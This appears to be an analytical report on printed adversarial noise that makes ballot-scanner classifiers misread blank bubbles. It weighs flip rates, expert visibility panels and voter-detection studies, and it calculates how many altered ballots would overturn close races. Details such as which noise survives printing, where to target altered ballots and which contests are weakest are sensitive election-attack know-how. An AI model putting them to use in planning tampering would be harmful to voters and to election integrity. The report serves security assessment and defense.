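One likely reason is that the noise patterns differ in coarseness. CaiT divides the image into patches of 5 by 5 pixels, and the l∞ and l2 attacks on it produce visible squares. If an attack darkens a whole patch by 16/255, the printer needs to print about 56 of the 900 available dots. It can do that quite accurately, and the patch stays darker even after some blurring. A pattern that varies from one pixel to the next requires the printer to place two or three dots correctly in each pixel, and a slight misalignment or blur averages the pattern away. Mahmood and colleagues also thought the noise looked heaviest on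 CaiT and the SVM, the two models on which it survived best. Neither study tested this explanation by measuring how coarse each pattern was.

Concentrating the noise in a few dark pixels may also help, because a printer reproduces a black speck better than a faint tint. The attack that can change 20 pixels by any amount has an l1 size of at most 20, so the l1 attack with a budget of 20 could have made the same changes. Yet the 20-pixel attack had a flip rate of 71% on printed ResNet-20 bubbles, against 5.8% for the l1 attack, and 81% against 58% on VGG-16. The l1 attack searched for the noise that worked best in the digital images, and on these two models it missed patterns that would have worked better on paper. The l1 attack did better on CaiT and the SVM. The 20-pixel attack is also easier to see, and the panel accepted only one altered pixel for this kind of noise.

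The 2026 researchers also tested whether the noise that printed most accurately was the most effective. They used three standard similarity measures to compare the computed pattern with the one recovered from the scan. None of the measures predicted success. One-pixel noise was the most accurate on two of them but flipped no bubbles. The l1 noise came fifth out of six on the same two.

This makes sense given how the attack works. For l2 noise, the typical difference between the computed and the recovered pattern was 0.058 per pixel. Over 2,000 pixels, this adds up to an l2 length of

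0.058 × √2,000 ≈ 2.6

The attack's budget was only 2, so printing and scanning changed the image more than the attacker did. But errors in random directions mostly cancel out. In the earlier example of a linear model, random errors of this size would move the score by about 0.05, while the attacker's noise moved it by 1.25. The similarity measures count every error, including the many that barely affect the model's output.

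### How well the results apply to real ballots

Each study used one printer and one scanner, and all four machines came from the same two brands. The choice of scanner may matter less than the choice of printer. Paulo and colleagues also repeated their scans on a second scanner and saw the same pattern, and raising the resolution from 300 to 600 dots per inch made little difference. But both of their scanners came from the same product line, and they used only one printer.

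A commercial ballot printer would probably use offset printing, which transfers ink from a plate. Mahmood and colleagues write that offset printing produces less noise than an office laser printer, so more of the attacker's pattern might survive. Nobody has tested this on bubbles. The team chose a laser printer partly because scanners must also read ballots that election offices print themselves.

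The researchers also computed each noise pattern from the classifier's weights alone, without accounting for the printer, the scanner or the denoiser. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, show how much this can matter. Their method prints an altered image, photographs it and runs the model on the photograph to measure the loss. It then calculates the gradient as if printing had changed nothing, adjusts the image and repeats. This works because darkening a pixel in the file generally darkens the same spot on paper, so the direction of the change is still right.

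Xu and colleagues tried this on six photographs, five of which the model classified correctly when printed without noise. Ordinary PGD noise of 4/255 fooled the model on all six images on a screen, but the model got three right once they were printed. When the noise calculation included printing, the model got none right. Six images are too few to estimate a success rate, and results from a phone camera may not carry over to a ballot scanner. Belousov and colleagues used the same shortcut to attack their dithering defense and report that the defense held, so an attacker could not rely on the shortcut. Still, the result from Xu and colleagues is the clearest reason to think that the ballot studies underestimate the threat. Mahmood and colleagues themselves suggest that future attacks could include the denoiser.

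Having to reuse one pattern on thousands of ballots could help or hinder the attacker. The pattern would have to work on ballots scanned at slightly different angles. Li and colleagues showed that one physical pattern can work across many views when a single sticker of faint dots on a camera lens made a classifier give the label they wanted about half the time. An attacker could also print and scan many candidates and keep the one that flips most reliably, so the average flip rate may understate the attack's success. But the attacker would have to choose the pattern by testing it on real paper. When Kurakin and colleagues selected examples that had fooled the model with high confidence on a screen, printing destroyed 60% of those made with repeated steps, compared with 40% of randomly chosen ones.

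Some scanners would remove much of the noise before the classifier received the image. Both ballot studies used scans with 256 shades of gray, but Barretto and colleagues report that Dominion's scanners create one-bit images, in which every pixel is either black or white. Noise of 16/255 turns a white pixel from 255 to 239, which is far closer to white than to black. If the scanner applies a cutoff near the middle of the range, the pixel becomes white again. A scanner that dithers its image might preserve some of the noise as scattered black pixels. To get past a simple cutoff, the attacker would need specks dark enough to register as black, which voters would be more likely to notice.

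A manufacturer could use a trained classifier on a scanner that produces one-bit images, since the network that Barretto and colleagues trained on such images from Pueblo County made no errors on its test ballots. Neither ballot study tested an attack on one-bit scans.

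## Whether people can see the altered bubbles

Three kinds of people might see an altered bubble. A voter reads the ballot for names and contests, not print defects. An official who checks a delivery of ballots looks for defects, but usually without magnification. An examiner who suspects tampering can compare a ballot with a reference copy under a magnifier.

Neither ballot study tested any of these situations. In the 2025 study, the researchers judged visibility themselves, and in the 2026 study, they asked six US election security experts. The experts' situation was closest to that of an official who has been told what to look for. No ordinary voters took part, and neither study reports a comparison under magnification.

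The examiner could detect the alteration most easily, because the inside of a blank bubble on a real ballot is bare paper. The two or three dots that darken a pixel by 16/255 are each about 0.02 mm wide, too small to see with the naked eye, but a magnifier would show them as specks of toner. The unaltered bubbles in the printed tests were reprinted scans, so they probably had stray specks of their own, which may have made the noise look more ordinary than it would on a real ballot.

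### How the studies set their limits

Mahmood and colleagues looked at images with increasingly strong alterations. On a screen, the noise began to show at 16/255 and was easy to see at 32/255, so they treated 8/255 as unnoticeable. For paper, they set the limit at 16/255. They do not explain the difference, but image size may be part of the reason. A printed bubble image is about 5 by 6 mm, and each pixel is 0.13 mm wide, which is near the limit of what normal eyesight can resolve at reading distance. A screen often shows the same image much larger.

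They conclude that a compromised printer could produce ballots that a scanner misreads "even if a voter inspects their ballots". That is a prediction, since they showed no ballots to voters.

For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, six experts reviewed printed examples of all six kinds of noise on four models and chose the budget they considered undetectable for each combination. This gave 24 answers for most kinds of noise, and the researchers applied the most common answers to all four models: 16/255 for l∞, 20 for l1 and 2 for l2.

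The study calls this majority voting, but none of the three budgets received more than 11 of the 24 votes. This matters little for l2, because 10 of the other 13 answers were higher. But 9 of the 24 answers for l∞ were below the chosen budget of 16/255, and 13 of the 24 for l1 were below the chosen budget of 20. The study justifies these budgets on the grounds that the average answers were higher than the most common ones, but the average for l1 was 12.25, which is lower than 20.

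The experts also disagreed widely. For the attack that ties each change to the local variation, one expert accepted 200 altered pixels on the SVM and another accepted only one. In four cases an expert gave no figure for one of the attacks that limit the number of altered pixels, possibly because even a single altered pixel was visible. Some recorded answers, such as an l2 budget of 4, match no budget the study tested.

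The study does not report the lighting or the viewing time, or mention any clean bubbles mixed in with the altered ones. The experts knew they were looking for noise, which probably made them stricter than voters would be. But a real ballot would have the altered bubble next to unaltered ones for the other candidates, which makes a difference easier to spot.

### What a single limit for all models hides

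Each attack computes its noise for a specific model, so noise within the same limit can look different on different models. The noise is most visible on CaiT, where it forms squares. For CaiT, all six experts chose 4/255 or 8/255 as the l∞ limit and 2 or 4 as the l1 limit. The study's main results for this model use 16/255 and 20, which none of the experts accepted.

The attack is much weaker at the lower limits. CaiT's robust accuracy on printed bubbles was 0.970 with l∞ noise at 8/255, compared with 0.540 at 16/255. If only blank bubbles flipped, the flip rate falls from 92% to 6%. With l1 noise at 4, robust accuracy was 0.746 instead of 0.501, so the flip rate falls from nearly 100% to about 51% under the same assumption. An attack that works on half of the altered bubbles is still a serious threat, and five of the six experts accepted l1 noise at 4.

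The table compares the study's budgets with the strictest expert's choice for each model. It assumes that an expert who accepted one budget would also accept any smaller one, and that only blank bubbles flipped. It omits ResNet-20, whose flip rate was at most 5.8% at the study's budgets for these three kinds of noise.

| Model and noise | Study's budget | Experts accepting it | Flip rate | Strictest expert's budget | Flip rate |
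|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT, l∞ | 16/255 | 0 of 6 | 92.0% | 4/255 | 0.2% |
| CaiT, l1 | 20 | 0 of 6 | 99.8% | 2 | 0% |
| CaiT, l2 | 2 | 4 of 6 | 99.4% | 1 | 37.4% |
| SVM, l∞ | 16/255 | 4 of 6 | 83.4% | 8/255 | 0% |
| SVM, l1 | 20 | 4 of 6 | 79.4% | 8 | 7.4% |
| SVM, l2 | 2 | 5 of 6 | 89.6% | 1 | 0% |
| VGG-16, l∞ | 16/255 | 5 of 6 | 0% | 8/255 | 0% |
| VGG-16, l1 | 20 | 2 of 6 | 58.4% | 4 | 1.4% |
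| VGG-16, l2 | 2 | 6 of 6 | 10.8% | 2 | 10.8% |

The l2 attack on CaiT is the best evidence that noise can be both faint and effective. Four of the six experts accepted a budget of 2, at which robust accuracy was 0.503 and nearly every altered bubble flipped. Even at a budget of 1, which all six accepted, more than a third flipped.

The SVM results also hold up fairly well. The experts' most common l∞ and l1 limits for this model matched the study's budgets, so adopting them would not change the figures. But two of the six experts set the l∞ limit at 8/255, and no bubbles flipped at that level.

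VGG-16's only high flip rate, 58.4% with l1 noise, depends on a budget that four of the six experts rejected. The experts most often chose a budget of 8, which gives a flip rate of about 11%.

The 2025 result for CaiT may need the same correction. Its flip rate of 86% was also measured at 16/255, and the rate was only 2.6% at 8/255. The 2026 experts judged a retrained version of the model with its own noise patterns, so their limits may not apply exactly to the 2025 result.

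### Why the budget is a poor measure of visibility

Research on photographs has found the same problem. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports an experiment on when people can just notice a difference between two images. None of the pixel norms tested matched people's judgments well, and neither did several more elaborate measures of image similarity. The 3-norm, which neither ballot study used, came closest but still left a lot of variation unexplained.

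The kind of noise can matter as much as its strength. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that interpret images, all with the same budget of 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 images and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images made with the most visible attack, but only about 30% of those made with each of the two least visible.

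In a second test, participants labeled each image "perturbed" or "clean", and half of the images were clean. They identified 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found a much higher detection rate. They showed 330 people photographs of birds, each in a clean version and four altered ones. Participants recognized more than 80% of the images altered at 8/255 but nearly always missed the noise at 1/255.

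These percentages do not transfer to ballots. A photograph has texture that can hide noise, whereas blank paper is plain, so the same noise might stand out more in a bubble. But a printed bubble is tiny and printing blurs the pattern, which might make the noise harder to see. The studies do show that keeping noise within an l∞ budget of 8/255 or 16/255 does not guarantee that it is invisible.

### What a proper perception test would need

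Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, propose a definition of imperceptibility that depends on people instead of pixels. Participants rate how modified each image looks, without knowing which images are altered. An attack counts as imperceptible if

|average rating of altered images − average rating of clean images| ≤ Δ

where Δ is a small tolerance that the researchers choose. (Fazlija and colleagues use 0.2.) They developed this test for attacks that change colors or other features without a pixel limit, but it would work equally well for noise on bubbles.

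The clean images are essential because people sometimes see tampering that isn't there. Suppose 30% of voters say an altered ballot looks odd. If 28% say the same about a clean ballot, they can hardly tell the two apart, but if only 2% do, the noise is visible to many people. The share of clean ballots that people wrongly flag is the false-alarm rate, which can't be estimated from the expert panel's answers.

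Fazlija and colleagues also recommend checking that participants are paying attention, avoiding instructions that reveal the study's purpose, and recruiting enough people to support a statistical conclusion. In their test with 346 people, six attacks that were supposed to look natural all failed to do so. Earlier papers had often relied on automated similarity scores or small groups of raters.

For ballots, researchers should ask ordinary voters to fill in a complete ballot under normal polling-place lighting, with no time limit. They should randomly assign each voter an altered or a clean ballot and ask only afterwards whether anything had looked wrong. In a separate test, they could tell people about the noise and ask them to find it, to simulate an official checking ballot stock. The researchers should also print the noise on real ballot paper and leave the inside of the unaltered bubbles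 unprinted.

The number of participants matters because an attack could put the noise in front of thousands of voters. If 1% of them noticed it, an attack on 10,000 ballots would produce about 100 witnesses. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of voters notice, researchers would need to test about 300 voters and find that none noticed anything. If they test six people and none notices, they can rule out only noticing rates above 39% with the same confidence.

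### How often voters notice and report errors

When a voter notices something odd, officials learn of it only if the voter tells them. The best evidence on this comes from ballot-marking devices, which print the voter's on-screen choices. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They told 241 participants that the study was testing the usability of a new kind of voting machine. The ballot had 13 contests from the city's 2018 election, and the machines printed one contest wrongly on every ballot, for example by switching the vote to another candidate.

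An observer recorded whether each person looked at the printed ballot for at least two seconds before putting it in the scanner. The researchers also tried several ways of encouraging people to check their ballots.

| Condition | Participants | Looked at the ballot | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encouragement | 91 | 39.7% | 6.6% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Reminder at check-in | 30 | 46.7% | 6.7% |
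| Told at the scanner that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92.0% | 16.0% |
| Asked at the scanner whether they had checked every choice | 31 | 38.7% | 12.9% |
| Given a list of candidates and told that the paper is the official record | 13 | 100% | 38.5% |
| Given a list of candidates and asked whether they had checked | 21 | 95.2% | 85.7% |

Without encouragement, only about one in six of those who looked at their ballot reported the error, although the wrong choice was plainly printed. Neither the sign nor the early reminder helped significantly. People who had a list to compare with the printout did best, but the researchers had chosen their candidates at random. Voters who bring their own lists might check less carefully.

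In the exit survey, 44 participants mentioned a discrepancy, and five of them thought they might have caused it. Three participants worried that they would not know what to do about a wrong ballot in a real election.

Other research finds that many voters do not check their printed ballots. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) concludes that voters mostly can verify a printed ballot but mostly don't. In a study commissioned by Georgia's secretary of state and obtained by the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 49% of Election Day voters looked at their printed ballots for at least one second. Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* cites observations at another polling place, where half of the voters did not inspect their printouts and the others looked for an average of 3.9 seconds.

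All of these studies concern wrong or missing choices on machine-printed ballots, not faint noise in blank bubbles. Voters who fill in a ballot by hand have to look at the paper, so they might be more likely to see an obvious flaw. But faint gray is much harder to spot than a wrong name, and voters have little reason to study the bubbles beside candidates they don't support. The experiments therefore cannot show what share of voters would notice the noise, but they suggest that many who noticed it would not report it.

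A false overvote message would give some voters a reason to look again, but some of them might blame themselves, as participants in Ann Arbor did.

### What a hand counter would see

If voters overlook a wrong choice printed by a ballot-marking device, a hand count won't correct it because the paper itself is wrong. Bernhard and colleagues therefore argue that the security of these devices depends on voters catching such errors.

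Printed noise leaves the voter's choice visible on the paper. If the noise is too faint for a voter to see, it is also too faint for a hand counter to mistake for a vote, so the counter records the choice the voter marked, or no vote if the voter skipped the contest. The attacker cannot avoid this, because the noise has to fool the classifier without looking like a mark to people.

A hand count would probably be right even if the noise were somewhat visible. The person counting has to decide whether the voter marked the bubble, and a light haze or a few specks look more like poor printing than a pen stroke. To mislead that person, the attacker would have to print something that looked like a real mark, and voters would then receive ballots that already looked partly filled in.

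However, a hand count may not recover a voter's original choice if the voter changed the ballot in response to a false overvote message. The paper ballots can also correct the result only if officials examine them, which depends on each state's rules for audits and recounts.

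## How many altered ballots would change a result

An attacker needs only one altered bubble image that works, because the printer can copy it onto every ballot. To overturn a two-point lead in a legislative race with 34,000 ballots, the attacker would still have to alter at least a thousand ballots, and possibly several thousand. The number depends mainly on what happens to ballots that the scanner wrongly reports as overvoted.

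### One image on many ballots

Printing and scanning vary slightly from sheet to sheet, so the classifier may read one copy of an attack image as marked and another as blank.

The flip rates from the printed tests only roughly indicate how often copies of one image would succeed, because those tests used hundreds of different patterns for each model and budget. A flip rate of 80% could mean that every pattern works four times out of five, or that four in five patterns always work and the rest never do. In the second case, testing the patterns on paper would reveal one that always works.

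Copies might also fail in groups. If one town's scanners produce slightly lighter images than another's, the same bubble might flip on nearly every ballot in one town and almost none in the other. The calculations below assume that each copy succeeds or fails independently.

### Races that one ballot could decide

Suppose again that the attacker wants Adams to beat Baker. One altered ballot changes the gap between them by at most one vote, either by adding a vote for Adams or by cancelling one for Baker. It can break a tie or turn a one-vote lead for Baker into a tie, but it cannot erase a two-vote lead.

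In 2017, a single ballot affected which party would control Virginia's House of Delegates. Republican David Yancey appeared to have won the 94th District by 10 votes, but a recount put Democrat Shelly Simonds ahead, 11,608 to 11,607. Amin and Ress report in *That Single-Vote Victory in Key Virginia Race?* that the next day three judges awarded Yancey a ballot that recount officials had rejected as an overvote. The voter had filled in both candidates' bubbles and drawn a slash through the one for Simonds. The ruling tied the race, and Virginia breaks ties by lot. Yancey won the draw, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Republican wins drawing in Virginia to decide political majority of House*. A win for Simonds would have split the chamber 50–50.

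Several races in the November 2026 elections were tied or decided by one vote. Four incoming members of the New Hampshire House won by one vote, according to a Boston Globe report relayed in *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (Political Wire, 2026). In a district representing Franklin, New Hampshire, Vivian Marie Hall was three votes behind on election night and won by one after a recount (Wisniewski, 2026, *After a recount, NH House seat decided by a single vote*). Two candidates for mayor of Spring Lake Park, Minnesota, tied at 1,401 votes each (Sanders, 2026, *Mayoral race could be decided by which name is drawn from bag*).

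Ballotpedia's *Last year, there were 66 elections decided by 10 votes or fewer* covers elections nationwide in the year to September 2024. The margin was five votes or fewer in 35 of them. The largest election, a county commission race in Orange County, Florida, was decided by two votes out of 28,122.

An attacker has to prepare the altered ballots before anyone votes, and could not have picked out these races in advance. Suppose that each of 34,000 voters has a 44% chance of choosing Adams, a 44% chance of choosing Baker and a 12% chance of skipping the contest. Even in this perfectly balanced race, the probability of an exact tie is only about 1 in 430, so a single altered ballot would almost certainly make no difference.

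### A low flip rate on every ballot

Mahmood and colleagues use an example to show that an attack can change a result even if most altered bubbles don't flip. Baker leads Adams by two points, and 12% of voters leave the contest blank, as in Nevada's state legislative races in 2020. The attacker alters every ballot, and 10% of the altered bubbles flip. When the scanner reports a false overvote, 30% of the affected Baker voters cast the ballot anyway and lose their vote. The others ask for a new ballot, and their votes count. The attacker wants Adams to win by half a point, because a closer result often triggers a hand recount.

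The published example gives Baker 41.5% and Adams 39.5%. These shares leave 19% of ballots blank, not 12%. (Mahmood and colleagues may have used the 19% from the Leon County audit by mistake.) With 12% blank, a two-point lead means 45% for Baker and 43% for Adams. The attack then changes the totals to

Adams: 0.43 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.442

Baker: 0.45 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.4365

With the correction, Adams wins by 0.55 points, so the study's conclusion doesn't change. The published shares give Adams a lead of only about 0.4 points, short of the half-point target, so the correction slightly helps the attacker.

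The blank contests alone add 1.2 points to Adams's total, which would leave Baker ahead by 0.8. The other 1.35 points come from Baker voters who cast a ballot that the scanner had reported as overvoted. If fewer than about 18% of the affected voters did this, Baker would still win. The 30% in the example is an assumption.

Mahmood and colleagues also write that a flip rate of 5% can change the outcome of certain races. Under the same assumptions, that rate would move the margin by about 1.3 points, enough to overturn a one-point lead but not a two-point one.

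Some voters would have the same problem with their replacement ballot, because it would carry the same noise. Mahmood and colleagues estimate that this would affect 0.13% of ballots, or 43 in an average Nevada legislative race, but the assumptions in their example imply about 0.3%, or roughly 100 ballots. The researchers appear to have used the share of voters who cast the rejected ballot (30%) instead of the share who ask for a new one (70%).

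### Working backwards from the margin

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* derives a formula for the number of ballots an attacker would have to alter to change a result. The formula assumes that the classifier misreads every altered bubble and that every overvote cancels the voter's choice.

Let p_a and p_b be the shares of voters who choose Adams and Baker, and p₀ the share who skip the contest. Baker's lead, as a share of voters, is Δ = p_b − p_a. An altered ballot reduces the lead by one vote if it goes to a Baker voter or to someone who skips the contest, and leaves the lead unchanged if it goes to an Adams voter.

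On average, each altered ballot therefore reduces the lead by the share of voters who choose Baker or nobody:

d = p₀ + p_b = 1 + Δ − p_b

The study uses the second form, which follows because the three shares add up to 1. To erase the lead on average, the attacker has to alter a share Δ/d of the ballots.

In 2020, the average Nevada legislative race had about 34,000 votes. With 45% for Baker, 43% for Adams and 12% blank, Baker leads by 680 votes, and d is 0.57. The attacker needs

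0.02 / 0.57 ≈ 3.5%

of the ballots, or about 1,190. Of these, about 510 go to Adams voters and have no effect. Another 143 or so go to voters who skip the contest, and the remaining 537 cancel votes for Baker. Almost four-fifths of the effect therefore comes from the overvotes.

Altering 3.5% of the ballots gives Adams only an even chance, because the attacker controls neither how people vote nor who receives the altered ballots. For a 95% chance of winning, the attacker has to alter more:

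altered share ≈ Δ/d + 1.645 × σ/d

Here σ is the standard deviation of the lead, which measures how much the lead varies by chance, and 1.645 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. With 34,000 ballots, σ is about half a percentage point, or 171 votes. The extra term adds about 1.5% of the ballots, bringing the total to about 5%, or some 1,690 ballots. The attacker would need to alter almost 2,000 ballots to give Adams a 95% chance of winning by at least half a point.

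The 2026 study solves a quadratic equation to get the exact answer, because σ depends slightly on how many ballots the attacker alters. Its appendix describes the answer as the smaller of the two solutions, but the printed formula correctly gives the larger one. The smaller solution, about 2% in this example, is the point at which Adams has only a 5% chance of winning.

Chance matters more in small districts, so the attacker would have to alter a larger share of the ballots. With the same vote shares but only 5,000 ballots, the attacker would have to alter about 7.3% of them, or only about 360 ballots, for 95% confidence.

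The 95% figure is optimistic for the attacker because it assumes the attacker knows the candidates' true levels of support. The 2026 study suggests estimating them from polls or past elections, but such estimates can be wrong by several points. If the attacker plans for a two-point lead and alters 5% of the ballots, but Baker turns out to be four points ahead, the attack moves the margin by just under three points and Baker still wins. Altering more ballots would guard against this, but more voters would then face false overvotes.

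### If voters or officials correct the overvotes

If every Baker voter who gets a false overvote message goes on to cast a valid ballot, only the blank contests help Adams. Each altered ballot then reduces the lead by p₀ on average, and the attacker needs a share of

Δ/p₀ = 0.02 / 0.12 ≈ 16.7%

This is nearly five times as many ballots as before. The 2026 study does not include this case, but the same method applies. The table gives the approximate number of altered ballots for different leads, assuming 34,000 ballots, 12% of them blank in the contest, and a 100% flip rate.

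| Baker's expected lead | Overvotes cancel votes, even chance | Overvotes cancel votes, 95% chance | All overvotes corrected, even chance | All overvotes corrected, 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 510 | 0 | 2,380 |
| 0.5 points | 300 | 810 | 1,420 | 3,810 |
| 1 point | 600 | 1,100 | 2,830 | 5,230 |
| 2 points | 1,190 | 1,690 | 5,670 | 8,080 |
| 5 points | 2,910 | 3,380 | 14,170 | 16,620 |

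Even an attacker who knows that the two candidates have exactly equal support would need to alter about 510 ballots, rather than just one, to have a 95% chance of winning (top row).

Real elections would fall between these extremes. If 30% of affected voters cast the overvoted ballot anyway, as in the 2025 example, the attacker needs to alter about 7.8% of the ballots, or 2,670, for an even chance of changing the result. This assumes that replacement ballots work, but some of them will be altered too if they come from the same stack. If an attacker altered every ballot with noise that always worked, Baker's supporters could not cast a valid vote, and poll workers would soon notice.

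### How scanners treat overvotes

The rules differ between states, and between polling places and central counting. The federal guidelines let officials decide whether to turn on the overvote warning at polling places, but Florida law requires every machine used for in-person voting to provide overvote protection, according to FFEC (2022), a Florida elections group. The assumption that every false overvote takes a vote from Baker therefore poorly describes in-person voting in Florida, unless most voters override the warning.

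With postal ballots, only officials can correct a false overvote. If they have set the central scanner to stop at overvoted ballots or divert them, they can check the paper and restore the vote for Baker. Otherwise, the scanner cancels the vote and nobody finds out. This setting could make postal ballots either the least or the most useful ones for the attacker to alter.

A ballot with printed noise should be easier to judge than most of the cases covered by state rules on voter intent, because only one of its bubbles has visible ink from the voter. VPAP's *Added Ballot and State Guidelines to Determine Voter Intent* reports that Virginia's elections department had published 130 examples of disputed ballots when the judges ruled on the one in Newport News. None matched it exactly, but two were somewhat similar, with more than one filled bubble and an extra mark.

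A recount that relies on machines could correct the cancelled votes but miss the added ones. In the Virginia recount, according to Amin and Ress, machines did most of the counting and set aside three kinds of ballot for people to review: overvotes, write-ins and ballots with no bubble filled in. Baker would recover the cancelled votes under this procedure. But if a voter skipped the contest and the machine read the altered bubble as marked, it would count the ballot as an ordinary vote for Adams and not set it aside.

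In the example with 1,690 altered ballots, about 200 false votes for Adams would remain after such a recount. Baker would still correctly win, but by about 480 votes instead of the true margin of 680. In a closer race, the remaining false votes could change the outcome.

### When only some of the bubbles flip

The flip rate is the last piece of the calculation. Let s be the flip rate and r the share of falsely overvoted Baker ballots that voters cast anyway and that nobody corrects later. For an even chance of winning, the attacker needs to alter a share of

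Δ / (s × (p₀ + r × p_b))

With r = 1 and s = 1, this is the 2026 formula without the allowance for chance. With the values from the 2025 example, it gives

0.02 / (0.1 × (0.12 + 0.3 × 0.45)) ≈ 78%

The attacker in that example altered all the ballots, which is why Adams finished slightly ahead.

Dividing by the flip rate also works for the 95% figures if the copies succeed or fail independently. Altering 10,000 random ballots with a flip rate of 50% then has the same effect as altering 5,000 random ballots with a flip rate of 100%. If the copies fail in groups, for example because one town's scanners read the noise differently, the result is less predictable and the attacker needs a larger safety margin.

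If the flip rate is below 3.5%, the attacker can't overturn a two-point lead in the 34,000-ballot race, even by altering every ballot and with every overvote cancelling a vote. Among the research models, ResNet-20 had a flip rate of 2.2% with printed l2 noise, while nearly every altered bubble flipped on CaiT. At VGG-16's rate of 10.8%, the attacker would need to alter about 11,000 ballots for an even chance of overturning the lead. None of the models' rates was measured on a scanner in use.

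The number of altered ballots needed also depends on where they are used. The 2026 study assumes that they are scattered at random, but a printer supplies whole towns. Suppose that overvotes cancel votes and 12% of voters skip the contest. In a town where Baker has 60% support and Adams 28%, each altered ballot reduces Baker's lead by 0.72 votes on average. In a town with the opposite split, the reduction is only 0.40 votes. Erasing a 680-vote lead would take about 940 altered ballots in the first town and 1,700 in the second. An attacker who could choose which towns' ballots to alter would therefore target those where Baker is strongest, although more voters there would see a false overvote message.

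### How many races are close enough

Most state legislative races are not close. In 2024, 5,807 seats were up for election, and the average margin of victory was 27.3 percentage points, according to Ballotpedia's *Margin of victory analysis for the 2024 state legislative elections*. The margin was half a point or less in 47 races. Ballotpedia's *What to know about the margins of victory* reports that the winner led by fewer than 100 votes in 64 races, compared with 103 in 2022. Far fewer seats are up for election in odd years, and Ballotpedia (2026) found only two races within half a point in 2025, both in New Jersey.

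A few of these races could have changed who controlled a legislature. In 2024, the Democrat won Minnesota's House District 54A by 14 votes, and the chamber ended up tied at 67 seats each. Assuming a 12% blank rate and noise that always worked, altering about 25 ballots would have erased that lead on average if overvotes cancelled votes, or about 117 if voters or officials corrected every overvote. An attacker planning before the election, without the benefit of hindsight, would have had to alter many more to be confident of winning.

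Mahmood and colleagues counted close legislative races in five presidential battleground states in 2020. They write that 15% had a margin of less than five points, but the counts in their table add up to 69 of 776 races, or 9%. In 21 races, the margin was less than two points. For four of the states, they give the share of ballots left blank in legislative races. The last two columns of the table below, calculated from these shares, show how many ballots an attacker would need to alter for an even chance of overturning a two-point lead, if the classifier misread every altered bubble.

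| State | Races | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Left blank | Altered share, overvotes cancel votes | Altered share, all overvotes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 52 | 12 | 3 | 11.7% | 3.5% | 17.1% |
| Georgia | 236 | 14 | 5 | 8.9% | 3.6% | 22.5% |
| Pennsylvania | 228 | 12 | 3 | 7.0% | 3.7% | 28.6% |
| North Carolina | 170 | 15 | 4 | 4.7% | 3.7% | 42.6% |

The blank rate hardly matters if overvotes cancel votes, because most of the effect then comes from the ballots of Baker's supporters. If voters or officials correct the overvotes, the effect depends entirely on the blank rate, and the attack is two and a half times as hard in North Carolina as in Nevada.

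Statewide averages may overstate how many voters skip a close race, because people are probably more likely to leave a contest blank if it has only one candidate. Half of the 180 winners in Georgia's House elections in 2024 had no opponent, according to Ballotpedia. A close race there might have a much lower blank rate than 8.9%, which would make the attack harder if overvotes were corrected.

Neither study models contests for several seats. Arizona elects two House members from each district, which is why Mahmood and colleagues give no blank rate for the state. The New Hampshire district that Hall won by one vote also has two seats. A voter there who chooses only Baker has a vote left over, so the scanner could count an altered bubble as a vote for Adams without reporting an overvote. The attacker would gain from every voter who did not use all their votes, including some who had voted for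 Baker, so multi-seat contests could be more vulnerable than the blank rate alone suggests.

### Why the top of the ticket is a poor target

If voters or officials correct every overvote, the attack cannot overcome a lead larger than the share of voters who skip the contest, and very few skip the presidential contest. Suppose 1% skip it in a state where Baker leads Adams by two points. Even if the attacker altered every ballot, Adams could gain only one point.

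If the overvotes did cancel votes, the attacker would need to alter about 194,000 ballots for an even chance of changing the result. About 98,000 of them would go to Baker voters, and the scanner would report an overvote on each of those. The attacker would probably also have to compromise many printers, since printers may differ from place to place within a state.

After each general election, every Florida county must report the number of overvotes and undervotes in the presidential or governor's race and the likely reasons for them, according to the Florida Senate's *Analysis and reports of voting problems* (2025). The state uses these totals to assess each type of voting system, as in the Florida Department of State's *Analysis and Report of Overvotes and Undervotes 2020 General Election* (2021). The requirement covers only the top race on the ballot, so these figures would not show a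 rise in overvotes in a state legislative contest.

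## Checks inside the scanner that could resist the attack

A scanner with a trained mark classifier could also measure how dark each bubble is. If the classifier labeled an almost white bubble "marked", the scanner could send the contest to election officials instead of counting a vote. Nobody has tested this check against printed noise, but the perturbation budget limits how dark an altered bubble can get, so a calculation gives some idea of how well the check would work.

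### A darkness check beside the network

An l∞ budget of 16/255 lets each pixel darken by at most 6.3% of the range from white to black. The bubble's average darkness therefore rises by at most 6.3 percentage points, whatever the bubble's size. Dominion's default lower threshold is 12%, so a darkness rule with that setting would still classify the altered bubble as blank.

For l1 and l2 noise, the limit depends on the size of the target area, the part of the image where the scanner measures darkness. The reading rises most if the attacker puts all the noise inside that area. If the area has *n* pixels, the largest rise is 20/*n* for an l1 budget of 20 and 2/√*n* for an l2 budget of 2. The whole image has 2,000 pixels, and the largest oval that fits inside it covers about 1,570.

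| Noise and budget | Target area of 2,000 pixels | 1,000 pixels | 500 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| l∞, 16/255 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| l1, 20 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| l2, 2 | 4.5% | 6.3% | 8.9% |

All of these are below the 12% threshold. The target area would have to be smaller than about 280 pixels for l2 noise to reach it, and smaller than about 170 pixels for l1 noise.

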